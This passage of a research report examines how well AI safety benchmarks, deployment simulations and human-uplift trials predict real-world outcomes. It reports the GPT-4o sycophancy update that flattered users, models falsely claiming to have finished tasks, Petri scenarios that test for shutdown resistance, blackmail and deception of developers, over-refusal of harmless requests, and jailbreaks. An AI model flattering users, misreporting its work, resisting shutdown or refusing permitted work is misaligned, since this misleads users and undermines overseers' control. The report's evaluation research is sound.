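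Forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for those based on WildChat. This is consistent with a test predicting better when its prompts resemble what people will actually ask. WildChat is old, and about two-thirds of the conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample had at most two user messages, while 3% contained only a greeting.

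Forecast errors were about 37 times larger for behaviours connected with agentic work than for the other behaviours. In agentic work, a model uses tools and carries out a task over many steps. Sheahan and Carroll put six behaviours in this group, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. The average error across all the honesty-related behaviours was only a factor of 3.6, so a few extreme misses probably account for much of the 37-fold difference. The weakness is still serious, because people increasingly use models for agentic work and WildChat contains very little of it.

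Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error on the honesty-related behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a confident-sounding reply looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll then ran 15 models from four companies on WildChat prompts and ranked them. The ranking was close to the one from Petri, a tool Anthropic built to test models in invented scenarios, but both rankings could still be wrong about how the models behave in production. AI companies cannot share private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll had no production rates for the other companies' models to check against. They were also unsure how to interpret the match.

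### A release that passed its tests

OpenAI's best-known failure to predict a model's behaviour came before any of this work. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By that Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

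OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update passed before release. Offline tests, which run a model on stored prompts, generally looked good. So did A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the test results and released the update because the users who tried it had liked it.

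No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems, but they had not yet produced a test that could stop a release. The offline tests may have been accurate about everything they covered, but their good results could not show whether the model was sycophantic.

The A/B tests had a different weakness. They measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably helped make the model more agreeable. So the company was partly testing the model on the same kind of approval it had trained the model to get. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published days after the release, OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

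This case shows that a model can score well on a set of tests and still have a problem that users notice within two days. But it is a single case, well known because the tests failed, so it can't show how often models that pass such tests go on to misbehave. OpenAI also published no rate of sycophantic replies before or after the update, so nobody can say how large the error was.

Deployment simulation might have caught the problem, because ordinary conversations would have produced the flattery. But someone would have needed to look for it, either with a grader for sycophancy or through the audit. The 20 behaviours in the later study still do not include sycophancy, although two of them, reinforcing delusions and encouraging emotional dependence, are close to it.

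OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a later case in which the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model behaved in ways that no existing test had captured.

### What OpenAI counted

In all the numerical comparisons, the outcome is a grader's label on a transcript. Williams and colleagues used the same grader for the simulated and real replies, so the two rates are comparable, but both include the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all subtle lies, it will miss about half in both sets, and the forecast will still look accurate. A close match therefore shows that the simulation resembles real use, but not that the grader is right.

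OpenAI has found such errors. GPT-5.5 scored unusually badly on the Challenging Prompts for hate because the grader had penalised it for translating hateful text, which OpenAI's rules allow. OpenAI also says its grader for fabricated facts is less precise than the others. Fabricated facts influenced the failed test of the main hypothesis more than any other behaviour did.

Even a correct label gives little information about how much harm a reply caused. The grader flagged GPT-5.4 for violent wrongdoing in 15.9 of every 100,000 replies, or about one in 6,300. Some of those users may have been writing a novel and others planning an assault, but each reply counts once. A reply that passes every check counts as harmless, even if it gives someone the last detail they needed to cause harm.

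OpenAI sells the model and also counted how often it misbehaved. It chose the behaviours, wrote the graders' instructions and holds the conversations, which it cannot publish for privacy reasons, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. The firm that sold the ARS persuasion test was in the same position in this respect. But OpenAI's researchers published the failure of their main hypothesis and two corrections that weakened the case for their own method, which makes their favourable results more credible.

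Williams and colleagues asked other AI companies to make similar comparisons between public data and their own traffic. Until several do, the evidence covers only one company's chatbot over about eight months. An earlier comparison with a similar result also came from OpenAI, which reported in its GPT-5 system card that the model was safer than its predecessor, o3, both in controlled experiments and in production. OpenAI still presents results on difficult prompts as evidence of safety. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from production.

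The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked its crash ratings against the number of drivers who died. OpenAI's comparison covers the model's replies but not what users did with them.

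## Do benchmark scores predict what people do with a model's help?

Developers test models on biology questions partly because a user might try to make a weapon, and on medical questions because patients may act on the answers. In both cases the outcome also depends on the person using the model, who has to ask for the right thing, recognise a good answer and then follow it.

Studies that include people can measure three results: how well the model does alone, how well people do without it, and how well they do with it. A benchmark measures only the first. The outcome of interest is usually uplift, the difference the model makes to people's results. Suppose a model alone gets 90 percent of a set of problems right, while people get 50 percent right without it and 55 percent with it. The uplift is five percentage points, which can't be predicted from the model's score alone.

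### Novices in a laboratory

By mid-2025, leading language models were outperforming experts on benchmarks of laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and biological knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners do laboratory work. The study recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked on tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

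The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The researchers had chosen the models for their scores on three biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and the models ran without their usual safety classifiers. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

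The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed all three. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 percent with models and 12 percent without. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded, which suggests a true rate between about 2 and 13 percent, so the forecast that mid-2025 models would get about a quarter of such beginners through the sequence in eight weeks was clearly too high. But the forecasts also implied that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the confidence interval, so the trial could not rule out that models double a small chance of success. A doubling might matter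 a great deal if the task were building a weapon. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The secondary results mostly favoured the models. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent (p = 0.025). People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. An analysis designed after the trial pooled all the tasks and estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results suggest that the models helped somewhat. However, the researchers tested only for a benefit and did not adjust for the number of tasks tested, so the cell-culture result is weak evidence by itself.

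Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the details that matter, whereas a beginner has to work out what to ask and notice if the answer is wrong. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but the two groups asked for the right materials at about the same rate.

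Some of the necessary skills are also hard to describe in text, such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging by eye whether they are healthy. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Two-fifths of the people with models never uploaded an image to one. Participants who used the models most did no better at cell culture, though they may have asked for more help because they were struggling.

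These results don't show what trained biologists could do with the same models, or what beginners could do with stronger ones. Trained biologists can recognise a bad answer, and Hong and colleagues cite other work in which AI systems sped up experienced researchers. They also warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial was easier than reality in one respect, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped to pay for the trial, and a finding of little uplift suits its members. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main outcome in advance.

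### Members of the public with a chatbot

Researchers at Oxford kept every conversation from a medical trial, which makes it easier to see where the model's knowledge gets lost. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache. Three doctors had written the ten cases and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

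Participants had to choose a course of action and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups each used one language model, without knowing which. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

Given the full cases directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. Participants using any of the same models did so at most 34.5 percent of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those participants' odds, which implies that a little under half of the control group's answers included one. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time, while participants using them did so at most 44.2 percent of the time, about the same as the control group.

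The conversations show two separate losses.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Named one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The drop between the two columns mainly reflects what users left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to say. The models were also inconsistent. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed on the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

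The second loss was larger. The models named a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but only about a third of the participants' final answers contained one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, but only 34.0 percent of these were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed, 38.7 percent were relevant, which is hardly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. A person without medical training has little basis for telling which suggestions are right.

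Part of the gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had more chances to be right. The participants were also not ill. Real patients know their symptoms better than someone reading a description, but they may be frightened or in pain.

### Whether another test would have given warning

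Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. One was MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their cases and compared each model's score with the results of the people who used it. The scores were almost always higher than the users' results and largely unrelated to them. In several instances, a model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions while fewer than 20 percent of its users gave a correct answer.

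The other test replaced the participants with a language model told to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people did. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. In cases that were easy for simulated patients, real people were only slightly better at choosing what to do and no better at naming the condition.

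The study had only ten cases, and the researchers found only six exam questions for one of them, so it can't exclude a modest relationship between exam scores and users' results. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made a similar comparison with 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. It gave each question to two models alone, and also to people who could talk to one of those models before answering.

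Across the questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy alone and the accuracy of people using it was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculated that it would have been at least 0.88 if people had simply matched the model, so random error alone does not explain the low figure. The difference between the models was also larger on the benchmark than among people using them. GPT-4o beat the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points when both worked alone, but by nine points when people consulted the model immediately and five when they first tried the question themselves.

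In Chang and colleagues' study, most of the loss in accuracy came from how people asked their questions. They looked at questions that GPT-4o always got right by itself but that its users got wrong. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36 percent of those conversations, often because the user had asked a related question or left out a crucial detail. In the Oxford trial, more of the loss came after the model had answered, perhaps because Chang's participants had multiple-choice options, which make a right answer easier to recognise.

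More realistic tests predicted users' results better. Benchmark scores differed from users' accuracy by 21 points on average when the model could answer only with a single letter, and by 10 when it could answer freely. Chang and colleagues also trained a simulated user on real conversations. On new questions, its results with GPT-4o correlated at 0.63 with those of real users, compared with 0.49 for the model alone. With Llama, the correlation rose only from 0.61 to 0.65.

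Bean and colleagues tested only three models and Chang and colleagues only two, too few to show how well benchmarks rank models by their usefulness to people. The trial in the Boston laboratory does not compare models, because participants could switch between them freely.

### Health assistants in live clinics

A model can ask questions when a patient describes a problem poorly. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical benchmarks start after the hardest part, because they give the model a case that someone has already put into words. Doctors put a case into words by taking a history. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

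Google built its AMIE system to take the patient's medical history itself. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested it with 100 patients who had booked urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE questioned each patient by text chat up to five days before the appointment, summarised what it had understood and asked for corrections. It then listed possible diagnoses. Eight weeks after the appointment, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in the patient's records. AMIE had listed that diagnosis in 90 percent of cases and ranked it in the top three in 75 percent.

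That suggests better design can greatly reduce the loss that occurs when patients leave out information. But a doctor watched every chat, there was no comparison group, and the clinic had already screened out emergencies. Also, Brodeur and colleagues scored AMIE's list, whereas the Oxford trial scored people's own conclusions. Their 90 percent is therefore weak evidence about whether patients could have chosen correctly from the list without a doctor.

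Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, gives the model's help to clinicians instead. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read clinicians' notes as they type and, without being asked, shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. When GPT-4.1 graded the same kind of records, the reductions were larger, at 19 and 22 percent. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers worked for Penda, OpenAI and the local health authority.

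A randomised trial then measured how AI Consult affected patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. Expert reviewers rated notes from clinicians who had the tool more highly, and the odds that they judged a treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 percent).

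The control group did slightly better in those raw figures, but the AI group did better after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians. They estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23 percent, with a confidence interval from a 45 percent reduction to an 8 percent increase. The adjustment probably made such a difference because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23 percent of the AI group's patients but only 9 percent of the control group's. Under either analysis, the tool may have a modest benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

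Clinicians did not always follow the model's good advice. The reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92 percent of the model's recommendations as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of those cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The reviewers thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28.4 percent.

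But most of these patients would have recovered anyway, so any tool had little room to improve the result. Agweyu and colleagues reported that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Better notes may eventually lead to healthier patients, but for now note quality is another proxy for patient health.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

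In software, researchers can measure the outcome more directly, by timing real tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers simulated a coin flip to decide whether the programmer could use AI tools.

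The models of the time already scored impressively on coding benchmarks. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39 percent, machine-learning experts predicted 38 percent, and the programmers themselves expected 24 percent. Tasks instead took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent.

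Benchmark tasks are typically self-contained, and a program checks the result. The tasks in the trial came from projects with 1.1 million lines of code on average, and other programmers usually reviewed the finished work to a high standard. A model's suggestion therefore had to fit a lot of existing code, and someone had to spend time checking that it did. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they also needed less help than most people would.

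METR (2026) got different results in a second experiment with newer tools from August 2025. Ten of the original programmers took 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 percent less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. The experiment therefore left out many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

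Asking people is easier than running such trials, but the first experiment shows the risk of relying on their answers. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) called surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. It considered them flawed mainly because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

### Slow trials and early warnings

All these trials are slow compared with AI development. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time all three models they tested had successors. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last laboratory session. A developer can run a benchmark on every new model before release, but by the time a trial's results are published, few people may still be using the model it tested.

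Benchmarks might also measure knowledge that people can't yet use, which the trials would miss. If a model can answer experts' questions, people may learn to get at the knowledge in it, or a better interface may do it for them. AMIE, for example, did not rely on patients to know which symptoms mattered. In METR's experiments, a probable gain followed a measured slowdown by about a year. On this view, the high biology scores of 2025 were an early warning, and the laboratory trial was run too soon to detect the effect. The weakness of this argument is that the scores don't indicate whether beginners will catch up in one year or in ten, so no single trial could prove it wrong.

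In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Several AI companies did not wait for such data and added extra safeguards to models they released in 2025, because their tests could not rule out that the models would give beginners meaningful help with biological weapons.

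Whether a benchmark is good enough for such decisions depends on which mistake is worse. In the biology and Oxford trials, people achieved less than the high scores suggested. A developer who adds safeguards because a score is too high has mainly wasted money and refused some harmless requests. A health service that gives patients a chatbot because of a similarly inflated score may leave them worse informed than a search engine would have. Low scores carry a different risk, because people can do better with a model than the model does alone, as they did on 44 percent of questions with the weaker model in Chang and colleagues' study.

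Repeating the same trial with each new generation of models would show whether uplift rises with benchmark scores. METR came closest to doing this, but its second experiment was hard to run because many programmers now found AI tools so useful that they would no longer work without them.

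## What does a single safety score hide?

OpenAI's comparison of test results with ChatGPT traffic scored each behaviour separately, and the forecasts were far more accurate for some behaviours than for others. Most published safety scores combine many behaviours into one number. This makes models easy to rank, but readers can't tell which failures the number includes.

### Two models whose order depends on the weights

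Suppose two models each write 100,000 replies. A grader sorts the failures into mild ones, such as inventing a minor fact, and severe ones, such as helping someone plan an assault.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild failures | 200 | 300 |
| Severe failures | 10 | 2 |
| Score if all failures count equally | 210 | 302 |
| Score if a severe failure counts as 10 mild ones | 300 | 320 |
| Score if a severe failure counts as 20 mild ones | 400 | 340 |
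| Score if a severe failure counts as 100 mild ones | 1,200 | 500 |

Lower scores are better, so A is safer in the first two comparisons and B in the last two. The order changes when the weight on a severe failure passes 12.5, because B has 100 more mild failures than A but 8 fewer severe ones, and 100 / 8 = 12.5. Anyone who thinks that helping to plan an assault is more than 12.5 times as bad as inventing a minor fact should prefer B. If they saw only the totals, 210 and 302, they would choose A.

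Counting every failure equally is also a choice of weights. If 150 of a benchmark's 200 prompts test for rudeness and 50 test for help with weapons, rudeness makes up three-quarters of the score, whether or not the designers intended that. Yu and colleagues criticise HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, for averaging very different kinds of harm into a single attack success rate.

Heavier weights on severe failures also make a score less precise. With equal weights, A leads by 92 points, with a margin of error of about 44. When severe failures get a weight of 100, B leads by 700 points, but the margin of error is about 680 because the result depends almost entirely on 12 severe failures. The score that better reflects what people care about therefore needs far more data.

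### Severity times likelihood

Safety engineers usually define risk as severity multiplied by likelihood. For an AI model, this can be written as

expected harm = Σ (failure rate × share of requests × severity)

with one term for each type of request. A benchmark normally supplies only the failure rate.

Yu and colleagues added the second factor for Claude 3 Haiku. They took its refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to estimate how common each type of request is.

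| Category | Refusal rate | Share of requests | Estimated failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

(A table in the paper's main text swaps the refusal rates for violence and sexual content. The appendix has them the right way round, and the arithmetic works only with those figures.)

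The refusal rates differ by less than 20 percentage points, but the estimated failures differ by a factor of about 1,000. These estimates are probably too high, because benchmark prompts are chosen to be ones a model should refuse, while many ordinary requests about sex or violence are acceptable. Sexual content also accounts for 90 percent of the total, so a ranking based on that total would mostly reflect how models handle sexual content. Correcting this requires the third factor, severity.

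Copyright is a convenient case because courts put a price on the harm. Yu and colleagues started with GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6 percent failure rate on copyright requests that came with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. They assumed that 1 percent of requests are of this kind, that 0.2 percent of alleged infringements lead to a lawsuit, that a medium-sized service handles 3.65 million requests a year, and that a typical award is $31,591. Multiplying these gives about $14,000 a year, which they rounded to $10,000.

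The severity figure is the least certain part because awards ranged so widely. Replacing the typical award with a very low one ($345) changes the answer to about $150, and using a very high one ($2.9 million) changes it to about $1.3 million. An expected loss should also be calculated from the ordinary average rather than the typical award, and a few huge awards pull that average up. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve, the average is about 13 times the typical award.

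Courts don't set a dollar value on most harms, so somebody has to choose the weights. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues asked experts to convert four levels of clinical need into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. They then estimated that, in scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol carried about 14 times the potential harm of Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5. But 12.5 percent of each model's replies fell below the standard for a good reply. The gap came from the number of users, since the calculation gave ChatGPT 59 percent of the market and Claude 3 percent. The estimate could help a health agency decide which company to contact first, but it would mislead a parent choosing between the two chatbots.

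Few benchmarks attempt any of this. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 36 distinguished levels of severity and 14 gave a principled reason for their levels. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found explicit severity weights in only two of 40 benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks.

### How benchmarks are built and used

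Other findings in the review of 210 benchmarks give reasons to expect that the scores predict real-world outcomes poorly. Eighty-one percent of the benchmarks tested only for risks their designers already knew about, and 68 percent used isolated, single-turn exchanges. Only 34 percent specified which risks they left out. A model could score well on most of these benchmarks and still fail in a long conversation or in a way the designers hadn't anticipated.

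*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences, most of which tested ability rather than safety. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks, and 17.1 percent chose at least some of their items at random from a defined set of possible tasks. Only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and 53.4 percent offered some evidence that they measured what they claimed to.

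In the review, 61.2 percent of the benchmarks measured a composite of several abilities or qualities. Of the benchmarks that defined what they measured, 47.8 percent used a contested definition, and the reviewers gave "harmlessness" as an example. Bean, Kearns and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a composite separately, though they accept that combining measures can help when none is adequate alone.

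Both reviews counted design features, so neither shows how often a benchmark's predictions are wrong. Careful design doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, and a badly designed benchmark might predict well by luck. Checking the predictions would require comparing them with real outcomes, but the *Taxonomy* survey found that researchers had not validated agent benchmarks against records of real incidents.

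People who build benchmarks often don't learn what happens to their benchmarks after publication. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. Those working in industry said they evaluated safety using user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and did not use published benchmarks. One developer put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference but never found out whether anyone adopted it. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark after publication.

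The developers also differed on how to handle disagreement among human raters. One had trained clinical experts over several rounds to reach a consensus on harm in mental health conversations. Another thought a benchmark should preserve the disagreement, because ideas of harm differ between communities. On that view, no single set of severity weights can be correct for everyone.

Five people recruited mainly through the researchers' contacts can't represent the field. But if their experience is common, the published score may have little influence on a company's decision to release a model.

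### Scores that rose with general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection to safety scores by asking whether safety benchmarks measured anything beyond how capable a model was. They tested 26 chat models on a dozen benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capability.

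| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
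| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a higher score on ETHICS or TruthfulQA, and present it as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing". An average across the table would also have hidden that sycophancy got worse as models became more capable.

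A benchmark that correlates highly with general ability can still be useful, since a more knowledgeable model may mislead people less often. The models also ranged from half a billion parameters to more than a hundred times that, and such a wide range tends to raise correlations. Newer models may have had more safety training as well as more general ability, so safety scores and ability could rise together without one causing the other.

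Newer tests support only part of the result. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on benchmarks labelled ethics, bias, privacy or unsafe behaviour often correlated more strongly with rankings on capability benchmarks than with rankings on other benchmarks under the same label. For example, the accuracy score from BBQ, which is often the only bias result that companies report with a new model, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than bias benchmarks. A BBQ question might say that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then ask who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might say John, but so might one that reasons poorly.

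For agents, the link with capability looks much weaker. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured capability with two knowledge tests and found that it correlated at 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks. Capability's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 among the first 21 models and −0.16 in a larger set of 40. Its correlation with resisting jailbreaks was 0.08 in the first set and 0.34 in the larger one. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of a model's general quality. Ren and colleagues' objection therefore applies well to tests of moral or factual knowledge, but not to safety tests in general.

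Studies find more consistently that safety tests disagree with each other. In Wang and colleagues' study, three agent benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored as the safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But it was the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, which tests whether models can identify unsafe behaviour in stored records. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well because it is unable to complete the task.

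Some of the disagreement is between opposite errors. Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more dangerous requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so an average of the two scores could be the same for an overcautious model and a reckless one. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often its warnings are right. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that calls every record unsafe scores

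F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

Because 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a model that labels every record unsafe would get an F1 score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, although all five could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones.

### A near-perfect match

Given so much disagreement, it is surprising that a ranking of models from OpenAI closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool. Sheahan and Carroll produced the OpenAI ranking by having 15 models reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts and using GPT-5.4 Thinking to check each reply for anything misaligned, without giving it a list of what to look for. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the rank correlation was 0.973. Of the 55 pairs of these models, 53 were in the same order. Together, these figures mean that moving one model two places would make the rankings identical.

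The two tests look very different. WildChat consists mostly of short, everyday conversations. *Alignment is not solved* (2026), by Jan Leike of Anthropic, is the source of the Petri ranking and describes how automated auditing works. One model receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the tested model can prevent only by harming people, and tries to provoke misbehaviour. Another model judges the transcript.

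Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. The hopeful one is that safety has a real common factor, so a model that behaves well in ordinary chats is also less likely to deceive its developers or resist shutdown. A cheap test on everyday conversations would then provide some evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour. The more cautious explanation is that ordinary failures, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, dominate Petri's overall score as well, so the two rankings agree because both mostly measure everyday quality.

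The second explanation needs no relation at all between everyday and severe failures. If a total score is the sum of two unrelated parts, its correlation with the everyday part is

r = σₑ / √(σₑ² + σₛ²)

where σₑ and σₛ are the standard deviations of the everyday and severe parts across models. If these are 30 points and 3 points, the total correlates at 0.995 with everyday failures and at only 0.10 with severe ones. Two such totals could rank models almost identically and say next to nothing about which model is most dangerous.

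The match may also have simpler causes. Leike describes newer models from several companies as better aligned than older ones, so ranking the models by release date might reproduce much of both lists. Both tests use a language model as the judge, which could also make their rankings agree. Desai and colleagues found, in a subset of their benchmarks, that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated their ranking with OpenAI's o3 as the judge, only 5 of 105 pairs of models changed order, but o3 might share the first judge's preferences.

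Publishing Petri's results by behaviour would be the easiest way to learn more. Researchers could then remove everyday failures from the Petri score and compare models of similar age. If the WildChat ranking still predicted which models deceive or undermine oversight, that would support a common factor. If it didn't, the composite explanation would be more likely. This test may not work for behaviours that have become very rare, because models that all score zero can't be ranked. Leike reports that one group of severe behaviours, "agentic misalignment", fell to essentially zero in Anthropic's models from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

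A broader study would measure each behaviour in several ways. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out the two standard requirements: tests of the same quality should agree with each other, and they should agree less with tests of different qualities. Researchers could test for deception and for fabricated facts, each in ordinary chats and in staged scenarios. If the two deception scores agreed no better than the deception and fabrication scores from the same kind of test, much of the agreement between scores would come from the kind of test used.

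Training experiments would be even more convincing. Researchers could train a copy of a model to invent fewer facts, then check whether it also deceives less in Petri's scenarios. If a common factor underlies both behaviors, both might improve, although narrow training could also reduce the invented facts without changing the underlying tendency.

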